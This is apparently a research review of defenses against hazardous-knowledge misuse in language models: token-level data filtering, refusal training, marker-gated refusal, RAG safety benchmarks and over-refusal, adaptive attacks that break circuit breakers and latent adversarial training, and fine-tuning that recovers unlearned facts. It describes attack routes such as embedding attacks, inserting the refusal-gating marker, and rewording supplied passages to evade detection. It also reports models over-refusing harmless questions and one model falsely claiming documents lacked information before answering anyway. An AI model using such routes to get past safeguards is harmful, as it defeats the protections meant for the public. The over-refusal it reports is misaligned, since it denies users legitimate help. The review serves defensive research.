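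So far, only one experiment, by O'Brien and colleagues, appears to have shown that circuit breaking blocks the use of supplied passages. EleutherAI released the models, including unfiltered ones with circuit breaking, so other researchers could run more tests without training anything from scratch. They could test the unfiltered models with circuit breaking on the same abstracts to see whether filtering contributes to the defense, and add abstracts from harmless biology to see how much the defense impairs ordinary use.

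## Can a model learn to refuse material it was never taught, and does the refusal survive when documents are supplied?

Small models that never learned medicine can learn to refuse medical questions. In one experiment, the model with the most thoroughly filtered training data refused them about twice as often as a model that had learned medicine. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a refusal survives when the prompt also contains a medical document. Ordinary chat models, which are trained to refuse but have had no such filtering, give many more harmful answers when a supplied document contains what the user asked for.

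Refusal training seems to complement data filtering, because a filtered model can still use a dangerous passage supplied in its context, as the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues showed. But a model has to recognize a subject to refuse it, and filtering removes the text that would teach it to do so. Someone who has never heard of chess can't follow an instruction to avoid discussing the Sicilian Defence. If language models have the same limitation, a developer must choose between a model that lacks the knowledge and one that reliably refuses.

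### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Removing whole documents works poorly because medical words are so widespread that only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A classifier that judged whole documents flagged 18% of them. Removing those deleted a lot of harmless text, since about half of their tokens were not medical, and still left medical words scattered through the rest.

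Rathi and Radford trained another classifier to label each token separately. Their milder method, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens out of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $x_t$ given the tokens before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The architect retired to Lisbon and later caught pneumonia", the word "pneumonia" stays in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict it. The stricter method, token removal, also replaces the word with a placeholder, so it never appears in the input.

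After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

The filtered models still tried to answer medical questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, when a refusal would have served the user better.

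### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

For the refusal experiment, Rathi and Radford took 1.8-billion-parameter models that already had chat training and trained them further to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. The health questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of consumers' common medical searches. The ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with anything medical removed. They tested the models on questions held back from training and repeated the training with three random seeds.

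The model trained with token removal refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, and its refusals of ordinary requests did not noticeably increase. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did best, but the document-filtered model now refused few ordinary requests, so its earlier refusals of such requests may have been partly due to the form of the refusal. Every model received the same refusal training, so the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have brought the unfiltered model up to the same level.

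Rathi and Radford propose an explanation: the model learns to tell tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. It can detect that "thrombus" is unlike the words in its training data without having learned what a thrombus is. Using probes, they found that the filtered models could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model, and that the gap shrank as the models grew.

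This would also explain why only token removal increased refusals. With loss masking, medical words still appear in the model's input when it predicts the words around them, so they are not completely unfamiliar. After document filtering, the medical words left in the remaining documents probably make medical text even harder to distinguish from familiar text. Refusal training may therefore not work well on the biology models of O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered whole documents.

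A model that recognizes a subject by its unfamiliarity should have trouble distinguishing topics within it. Rathi and Radford tested this with 61-million-parameter models, using papers on neurology and infectious disease. Probes on token-filtered models were much worse at distinguishing the two fields than probes on unfiltered or document-filtered models. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and discuss another.

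The refusal test did not require that kind of precision. The medical questions had been removed from Alpaca, so the models only had to separate health from everything else. The test also did not measure how often they refused harmless questions in neighboring subjects such as biology.

### Marking dangerous text instead of removing it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue instead that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the material it must refuse. Their method, Token Inoculation, therefore keeps the hazardous knowledge and trains the model to reveal it only after a special marker token.

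The first stage continues the model's general training on documents from the WMDP-Bio forget set. A program inserts the marker before each sentence that it scores as hazardous. Lee and colleagues convert sentences into vectors and find the direction that leads from typical clinical sentences to typical sentences about laboratory manipulation. A sentence's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that direction. At their chosen threshold of 0.15, the program marks 40.5% of the sentences.

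In the second stage, the model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed just before the answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal in place of the answer. If the material were a secret sauce recipe, the model would learn to give the recipe after the marker and to refuse without it. Lee and colleagues exclude the marker from the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. The marker is absent in ordinary use, so the model refuses.

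The method was tested on five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. Average accuracy on three harmless parts of MMLU fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training alone lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9% but cut the harmless average to 47.9%. The method worked less well on Llama 3.1-8B, where WMDP-Bio accuracy was still 30.2% and the harmless average dropped from 71.9% to 56.2%.

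Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had Qwen2.5-14B write its answers. The table shows one run of each method. The "actionable" column gives the share of answers to hazardous questions in which at least one of three language-model judges found practical detail that could contribute to harm.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered wrongly | Actionable | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
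|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles representations, the model answered almost every hazardous question incorrectly, but the judges still found actionable detail in 13.8% of its answers, so even wrong answers can be dangerous. Refusal training alone was the safest method by this measure, but it made the model refuse almost half of the harmless virology questions. Token Inoculation reduced that share to 30.1%, which would still inconvenience virologists.

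The method also leaves the dangerous knowledge intact. When the software running the model placed the marker at the start of the answer, accuracy on WMDP-Bio returned to 80.4%. When a user typed the marker into the question instead, the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also place the marker at the start of the answer. Lee and colleagues exclude that case and designed the method for models that a provider runs on its own computers.

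### Testing whether knowledge makes refusal more selective

Lee and colleagues define refusal selectivity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of harmless questions refused}}{\text{share of hazardous questions refused}}.$$

A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.75. If it refuses both at the same rate, it scores zero.

To test whether knowledge affects selectivity, they varied the share of correct answers among the marked training examples across five levels, from 30% to 100%, and kept everything else fixed. They ran the training five times at each level and excluded one run whose refusal rates fell outside limits they had set. Models trained on more correct answers also gave more correct answers after the marker. Across the remaining 24 runs, models that kept more of this knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean that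 the two always rise together). In a smaller version with answers several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68.

The experiment is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models would be, because Lee and colleagues assigned the training answers at random. Its weakness is that even the less knowledgeable models started from a chat model that already had knowledge of the subject, and some were then trained to give wrong answers. That contradictory training could make refusals less precise for reasons unrelated to a lack of knowledge.

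### Do the two results conflict?

Rathi and Radford found that the model with the least medical knowledge refused medical questions best, while Lee and colleagues found that refusal improved with knowledge. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the tasks. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from ordinary requests, which is possible by noticing unfamiliar words alone. Lee and colleagues' models had to refuse hazardous biology questions while still answering virology questions, which use largely the same vocabulary. When Lee and colleagues mapped the model's activations, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones.

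Token-filtered models failed to separate neurology from infectious disease, which supports this reading. They were worst at the kind of distinction that Lee and colleagues' test requires, so they would probably refuse both harmless and hazardous virology. Nobody has tested this prediction. Lee and colleagues compared their method with unlearning and refusal training but not with data filtering, and Rathi and Radford did not test refusal on closely related harmless subjects.

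Whether more knowledge always helps a model refuse is still disputed. The document-filtered model had more medical knowledge than the token-filtered one and less than the unfiltered one, but it was worse than either at distinguishing health questions from ordinary requests. Refusal therefore does not simply improve or worsen with knowledge. Partial filtering may be the worst choice for refusal because it leaves the model with too little knowledge to classify a question but too much exposure to the words for them to be unfamiliar.

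A developer's choice depends on what the model must refuse and who controls its weights. If the model can do without a whole subject, token removal makes refusal easier and leaves little knowledge for an attacker to recover. If it must discuss virology with students but refuse a small set of questions, Lee and colleagues' evidence favors keeping the knowledge, although an attacker who gets past the refusal can then access all of it.

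### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar puzzle. Filtering out hazardous biology made their models more resistant to attack, but two papers from 2025, *Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. Both papers suggested that a model has to understand harmful behavior to resist it.

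O'Brien and colleagues propose that the explanation in those papers applies to propensities, which are tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, and not to knowledge. Filtering had hardly helped with propensities in their own test of small chat models. The distinction fits the published results, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet varied only whether the target is a fact or a tendency.

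Rathi and Radford explain this by vocabulary. Most words in insults also appear in harmless text, so a model that has seen little toxic text has to judge how familiar words are being used. Medicine has many words of its own, and a model trained with token removal has never read most of them.

Refusal requires both a propensity to refuse and enough knowledge to recognize what a question is about. When hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, a model that has never seen the hazardous material is at a disadvantage in recognizing hazardous questions, much as it would be in spotting insults if it had never seen any.

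### "I don't know" and "I won't"

A model can decline to answer because it lacks the information or because the request is harmful. Researchers usually train these behaviors separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models kept their general ability when they learned to admit ignorance first and to refuse harmful requests second. Models trained in the reverse order refused many harmful requests but became much worse at other tasks.

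The difference matters when someone supplies a document. According to Rathi and Radford, refusal training on a filtered model only requires it to "refuse when asked a question it does not have an answer to". If the model has learned that, a passage containing the answer removes its reason to refuse. It may instead have learned to refuse whenever it sees unfamiliar words. A medical document would contain many more of these than a question does, so supplying one could make the model more likely to refuse, even when the request is a harmless one to proofread or translate the document. Rathi and Radford tested questions without documents, so their results don't show which behavior the model learned. They acknowledge that large models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples provided by a search tool.

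### Harmful questions with documents attached

The available evidence on whether models still refuse when given documents comes from ordinary chat models, which were trained on material about the subjects they refuse to discuss. Most of it concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and even when the set was safe, Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose much less, from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones.

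An and colleagues read a sample of these unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for harm, for example by turning a document on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting it. Other times it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that a request to summarize sources doesn't resemble the requests on which the model learned to refuse.

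Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested the effect more carefully in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing the documents themselves instead of relying on a search tool. They put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models under four conditions: no documents, a document with at least part of the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents on subjects such as birds and gardens. Another model checked that the same-topic documents did not answer the question. The table shows how often the models' answers contained the specific information requested.

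| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model revealed far more when a document contained the answer. Refusal training had kept Llama's rate at 6.4% without documents, but the rate rose to 41.3% when a document contained the answer. Not all of the revealed information was dangerous, because some questions concerned historical events and some answers were descriptive. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore had three automatic classifiers judge each answer, and counted it as harmful if at least two classified it that way. The harmful share was lower than the figures in the table,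 but it was also highest for every model when a document contained the answer.

Related documents that didn't contain the answer had a weaker effect than An and colleagues' results suggest. They clearly increased harmful answers only for Qwen, with a slight increase for Phi. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the requested information, then listed steps from its own knowledge. The two studies used different models and classifiers, and An and colleagues included categories, such as personal financial advice, that Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out. Safe documents can therefore lead to unsafe answers, but how often depends heavily on the model.

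Unrelated documents produced the fewest harmful answers, so a longer prompt does not by itself weaken refusal. However, many of those refusals had nothing to do with safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted refusals by the reason the model gave, and found that refusals for lack of information generally became more common with related documents and more common still with unrelated ones. The prompt had told the models to use only the documents, so a model asked about a crime and given an article on gardens could follow its instructions by saying that the article didn't help. This kind of refusal gives no protection when someone supplies an article that contains the requested information.

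These results suggest that a filtered model should be less prone to Qwen's mistake, because it has little hazardous knowledge to add to a harmless document. When the document contains the answer, filtering offers no such advantage, and preventing a harmful response depends entirely on refusal. The benchmark provides little evidence about biology in particular, because only five of its questions concerned biological weapons. On those five, a document with the answer increased harmful responses only for Qwen.

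### Harmless questions with harmful documents

A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a legitimate question because of the text supplied with it. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGREFUSE, a dataset for measuring this, with 2,970 examples in six domains, including medicine, chemistry and law. Each example pairs a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven short texts, in one of 15 arrangements of harmless and harmful texts. For instance, a question about how to evaluate chest pain clinically might come with two ordinary medical texts and one about forging a certificate.

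On the 495 held-out examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when all the supplied texts were harmless, but it refused much more often as the number of harmful texts increased. It refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law. Someone could exploit this by planting harmful text where a search tool will find it, causing the model to refuse harmless questions on that subject.

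Some of these refusals may have occurred because the supplied texts lacked the answer, not because the models were overcautious. Maskey and colleagues told the models to answer using only those texts, and when every text was harmful, the answer to a harmless question was probably missing. Their classification had separate labels for direct and indirect refusals but none for missing information, so the 53.4% may include both overcautious refusals and cases where the model was following the instruction.

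They reduced the refusals by changing each model's activations as it wrote its answers. At one layer, they took the average activation for harmless questions the model had answered and subtracted the average for harmless questions it had refused. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector lowered Llama's refusal rate to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. But they chose the layer and the multiple using part of the test data, and they reported results only for harmless questions, so we don't know how many harmful questions the altered models would still refuse.

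### Refusing a question and declining to use a passage

A model trained to refuse harmful questions may still work on harmful text that a user supplies. A user can paste in dangerous instructions and ask the model to translate them, summarize them or correct their grammar. These requests aren't suspicious on their own, because the danger is entirely in the supplied text.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested nine models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.2, on harmless tasks involving harmful text. The average rate of harmful responses ranged from 31.9% to 51.2% across translation, polishing and summarizing, and those responses stayed very close to the supplied text. A model that decides whether to refuse based only on the user's question would miss such requests.

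The studies covered different parts of the problem:

| Study | Question or task | Supplied text | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Health questions and ordinary requests | None | Refusal of the question |
| Lee and colleagues | Hazardous and harmless biology questions | None | Refusal of the question and accuracy |
| An and colleagues | Harmful questions | Mostly safe documents | Unsafe answers |
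| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Harmful questions | Documents with the answer, related or unrelated | Use of the answer, harmfulness and reasons for refusal |
| Maskey and colleagues | Harmless and harmful questions | Mixtures of harmless and harmful texts | Refusal of the question |
| *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* | Harmless tasks | Harmful text | Harmful use of the passage |

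The two experiments that trained models to refuse a whole subject did not supply documents. The experiments that supplied documents used models whose training data had not been filtered by subject, except for O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, which gave passages to filtered models that had no refusal training.

Rathi and Radford's setup could fill the gap without any dangerous material. A researcher could take the token-filtered model that refuses health questions, add a passage on treating a sprained ankle, and ask the same question again. If the model answered, its earlier refusal would have depended on lacking the information. The researcher could then ask it to translate the passage, which would show whether the refusal extends to any use of medical text. A third prompt could pair the passage with a cooking question to test whether medical words alone make the model refuse unrelated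 requests, as harmful texts seemed to do with Llama.

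## How well do the defenses hold up against adaptive attacks?

The defenses hold up badly against attacks designed specifically to beat them. Attackers have obtained harmful answers to every test request from models with circuit breakers, without changing any weights. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does no better when the attacker can choose among several attacks. But the harmful answers in these tests came mostly from the model's own knowledge, so the tests are weak evidence about whether an attacker could make a model use a supplied passage.

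### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

A static evaluation runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defended model. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker studies the defense and revises the attack based on which attempts fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most defenses.

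The designers of a defense usually know the standard attacks while they are developing it. They can adjust the defense until those attacks fail, perhaps without meaning to, and an attacker then only has to find a different one that works. Designers can't test every attack, since there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

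A test can only set a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. If the strongest attack so far succeeds on 30% of requests, a better attacker will succeed on at least 30%. A real attacker has no reason to use a weaker attack that succeeds on 5%, so researchers judge a defense by the strongest attack tried against it.

Averaging success rates across attacks can hide how vulnerable a model is to someone who tries several. Suppose a tester tries five attacks on ten requests, and each attack works on two of them. The average attack success rate (ASR) is 20%, but if each attack works on a different pair of requests, someone who tries all five will get an answer to every request. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defenses, recommended comparing attacks example by example instead of averaging over the dataset.

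### Re-evaluations of circuit breakers

Three later papers attacked the circuit-breaker models again, each with a different level of access:

- With access to the input embeddings, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached an ASR of 100% on both models, compared with 9.6% (Llama-3-8B) and 15.7% (Mistral-7B) in the original paper.
- With access to the model's gradients but control only over the prompt, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) raised the ASR on the Llama model from 2% to 23%.
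- With an automated attack that could only send prompts and read the answers, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench.

The last result matters most because it needed the least access, only the ability to send prompts and read answers, which any customer of a model provider has. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an attack can fool an automatic grader as well as the model.

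The original figures were accurate for the attacks that Zou and colleagues ran, but they are not estimates of what a determined attacker could do.

These results also weaken Zou and colleagues' argument that disrupting harmful internal states would stop unforeseen attacks. The successful prompts may have produced states unlike the ones in training, or the disruption may have been too weak or too late. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* notes that circuit-broken models often start to stutter late in an answer, which gives some support to the idea that the disruption came too late. If so, some answers counted as successes may be less useful to an attacker than the ASR implies.

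### What access to embeddings implies

An attacker who runs the model can replace the token embeddings with any vectors. This gives them a much larger set of possible inputs than someone typing a prompt, who is limited to the embeddings of real tokens, and the larger set is also easier to search.

Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models. They consider them relevant mainly to open models, which an attacker could also fine-tune.

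Their result is still informative about closed models, because it shows that the original success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% came from a weak attack. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are unusually fragile, since an attacker with unlimited control over the input vectors should be able to get almost any output from a model, and the same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler suggest using embedding attacks as a sanity check and treating any claim of high robustness to unlimited ones with caution.

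Some of the increase came from giving the attacker more chances. Schwinn and Geisler judged 20 answers for each request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. Without the additional answers, the attack's success rates were 51.7% on Llama and 57.2% on Mistral. Counting any success is reasonable for an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognize a good answer, but less so for a novice who can't tell which of 20 answers is right.

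Embedding attacks may also help a provider predict how well its model will resist prompt attacks. Che and colleagues tested 65 models after various kinds of unlearning and found that those more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. A provider has its model's weights, so it can run embedding attacks, the stronger test, even though its customers can't.

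### Fixed examples and attacks found during training

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of circuit breakers on training with examples prepared in advance. They compare it with earlier research on image classifiers, where models trained against precomputed attacks quickly failed against adaptive ones. Those models became meaningfully robust only when researchers searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only to the kinds of attack included in the search.

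The comparison isn't exact, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful requests and answers, not on attack prompts. But those texts were fixed, and so were the original representations that training pushed the model away from. Training did not include a search for harmful states that the circuit breaker would miss.

*MixAT* (2025) provides a more direct test by comparing two versions of a method that trains a model on reworded harmful requests while also perturbing their embeddings. One version generated all the attacks on the original model before training began, while the other generated new attacks as training went on. The researchers then ran several attacks on 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if at least one attack worked. On Llama-3-8B, 21 requests were broken when the training attacks were prepared in advance, compared with 10 when they were generated during training.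 On Zephyr-7B, the numbers were 10 and 5.

This is probably because the model changes during training. An attack that works at the start may stop working after a few updates, and further training on it then has little effect. A new search can find whatever weakness remains.

The exact numbers are uncertain. When *MixAT* attacked a different defended model three times with different random choices, the attacks broke 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. Still, the rate doubled on both models when the attacks were prepared in advance, which fits the pattern from image classifiers.

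### Why the search is not enough

LAT searches for a new perturbation at every training step, so it should avoid the problem of fixed attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why it can still fail. Ideally, a developer would minimize

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\right].$$

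Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, $\delta$ is a perturbation, and $w$ stands for the model's weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model behaves badly. The formula takes the worst perturbation of each prompt and averages the loss over all prompts.

Nobody can train on every possible prompt, so LAT averages over a finite set of $n$ examples. Training can fail because the search misses the worst perturbation or because the $n$ examples don't represent the prompts people will write. LAT reduces only the first error. If all its training examples are blunt requests, it protects the model against blunt requests and small changes to their activations, but an ordinary sentence with unusual wording may produce activations far from those covered in training.

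Hu and colleagues tested defenses on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests and five kinds of attack. When they trained the model on a fixed dataset with a search for perturbations of the embeddings, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of the requests. The rate was also 88% when they trained it without the search on a much more varied set of prompts written by a second model. Training with both the search and the varied prompts lowered the rate to 36%.

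That 36% is probably too favorable to the defense, because the strongest attack in the test used the same kind of prompt generator that had produced the training data, and nobody designed an attack specifically against the new defense. Results can also be much worse under different testing. The most robust Llama model in *MixAT* had a rate of 15% in the original paper and 77% when Hu and colleagues tested the method with different requests, attacks and grading.

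### Does LAT fare better than circuit breaking?

Hu and colleagues also compared LAT with circuit breakers under the same five attacks. The table gives the ASR for each.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | No added defense | Circuit breakers | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, asked repeatedly | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Search guided by gradients | 39% | 3% | 9% |
| Rewording by another model | 30% | 9% | 15% |
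| Many random variations | 99% | 56% | 0% |
| Varied prompts from a text generator | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| At least one of the five | 100% | 94% | 94% |

LAT has a lower mean attack success rate than circuit breakers (24% versus 35%) because it better resists repeated requests and random variations. But the two defenses are equally weak against an attacker who can use all five attacks. Both would have looked strong if the test had included only the first three.

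LAT also made the model answer fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound suspicious, its score fell from 66% to 44%. Circuit breakers scored 67%, but their training data included XSTest, so the comparison is not fair.

Other results are mixed too. *MixAT* reports that at least one attack succeeded for 40% of the requests to the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, compared with 90% for the undefended model. When the *MixAT* researchers trained their own version with the public code, the rate was 67.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they succeeded.

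Che and colleagues added LAT to the unlearning method RMU and measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Under the strongest prompt attack, accuracy was 39% with LAT and 34% without it. Accuracy was also higher with LAT before any attack, at 32% compared with 26%, so LAT gave no benefit in this experiment.

LAT was not among the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, so it has not been tried against the attack that completely broke circuit breakers. The published tests therefore don't show that LAT is more robust than circuit breaking against a capable attacker.

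### Can a broken defense still raise the attacker's cost?

A developer could reply that a defense doesn't have to stop everyone. If getting an answer takes a week of specialist work instead of a single question, most people will give up, including many who would have misused the answer.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do. They say that a defense that can be broken with a day of computation on a GPU cluster doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. But they accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and the same could be true of circuit breakers.

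To show that a defense makes attacks harder, researchers would have to measure attack success at different levels of effort, with and without the defense, and tune the attack separately for each model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a similar curve that plots attack success against the size of the change to the input, extended until the attack reaches 100%. For a language model, effort could be measured in queries, money or hours of expert work. If an attacker needed 10 queries to get answers to half the requests without the defense and 1,000 with it, the defense would have increased the effort needed for that success rate by a factor of 100.

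The curve would also have to separate the effort of developing an attack from the effort of using it. If one prompt works for many requests, one skilled person can find it and share it with everyone else. A defense that forces attackers to find a new prompt for every request is much more useful.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports a test of a different kind of defense, a detector that monitors a model's representations. An attacker who knew everything about the detector, including its threshold, had an attack success rate of only 7% while using 13 times as much computation. This is the right kind of evidence, although it gives only one point rather than a full curve of attack success against computation.

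The evidence for circuit breakers is weaker and mixed. In Hu and colleagues' test, circuit breakers lowered the success rate of the gradient-guided search from 39% to 3%, which suggests that someone using a ready-made attack would have to work harder. But Schwinn and Geisler's first changes to the embedding attack raised the attack success rate on Llama from 9.6% to 51.7% without any extra computation, and their method is now public.

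Any increase in the effort an attack takes helps more when a provider runs its own model, because the provider can limit queries, notice hundreds of failed attempts and close the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and nobody will see them.

### Do the results carry over to supplied passages?

In most of these tests, an attacker asked for something harmful and the model answered from what it had learned in training. None of the re-evaluations of circuit breakers included a hazardous passage for the model to use.

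An attacker might do better with a passage than with a request alone, because the model doesn't have to recall anything and the attacker controls much more of the text, including how the facts are presented. But the passage may also make the attack harder. To be useful, it has to contain the hazardous facts that a short, vague request can leave out, and those facts should trigger the circuit breaker. An attacker who rewrites the passage until it no longer triggers the defense may also remove the details that made it useful.

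A test of knowledge can also give a very different result from a test of harmful answers. Che and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress a Llama model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 70% to 26%, and the best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%. Circuit breaking looks much stronger on this test than on HarmBench, where Nasr and colleagues obtained a 100% attack success rate.

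However, Che and colleagues required a single attack to work on every question, while Nasr and colleagues could adapt their attack to each request. Che and colleagues required a single attack because one tuned to a particular multiple-choice question could force the model to pick the right letter whether or not it knew the answer. The models were also trained on different material, so the comparison doesn't show whether knowledge is easier to protect than refusal.

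The closest published experiment on supplied passages is the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues. In their main results, the only attack on that test also fine-tuned the model. They ran their prompt-only attacks on closed-book questions. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could get a circuit-broken model to use an abstract again by changing only the prompt.

In their Harry Potter test, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried short excerpts from the books in place of the summary. The original model's familiarity score was 0.705, compared with 0.032 after unlearning and 0.028 after unlearning with LAT. But the prompts were fixed, and this score also measured only whether forgotten knowledge returned.

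A researcher could run the missing test with harmless material. They could apply circuit breaking to a fictional restaurant's recipes, then ask the model questions about the recipes and supply passages that contain the answers. An attacker, without changing the weights, would optimize one piece of added text on half of the questions and test it on the other half. The researcher would then repeat the attack without the passages. If accuracy rose only when the passages were present, the attack would have restored the model's ability to use them. If it rose just as much without them, the attack would have brought back suppressed knowledge or helped the model guess better.

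## How long do the defenses last once the weights can be changed?

Fine-tuning usually undoes circuit breaking and unlearning within a few hundred steps, and sometimes a single step removes most of the protection. Data filtering lasts much longer because an attacker has to teach the model facts it never learned. That advantage disappears when the attacker can paste the facts into the prompt, so protection against supplied text lasts only as long as the suppression methods, such as circuit breaking, that are added to filtering.

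Researchers measure how long a defense lasts by how many training steps, or tokens of training text, an attacker needs to undo it. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of text.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changes the capabilities a model already has. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behavior on top of them, and a few steps of further training on a relevant task can bring back a capability that the wrapper had hidden. They warn that a developer can accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training the model for a seemingly unrelated task.

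In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) describe a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. One version uses 785 twentieth-century events and their years. They make a model unlearn all the dates, retrain it on 628 of them, and ask about the other 157. Knowing the date of one event is almost no help in working out the date of another, so a model that had lost the dates would still have to guess. If its accuracy on the 157 rises sharply, the dates were still in the weights after unlearning.

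They score the result by comparing the unlearned model with the original one after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-back facts}}.$$

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts the model had learned in its main training. This held for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects. The rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because lucky guesses count in both scores. If the original model scored 80% on a four-option test, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the attack had restored about 83% of the model's original lead over guessing.

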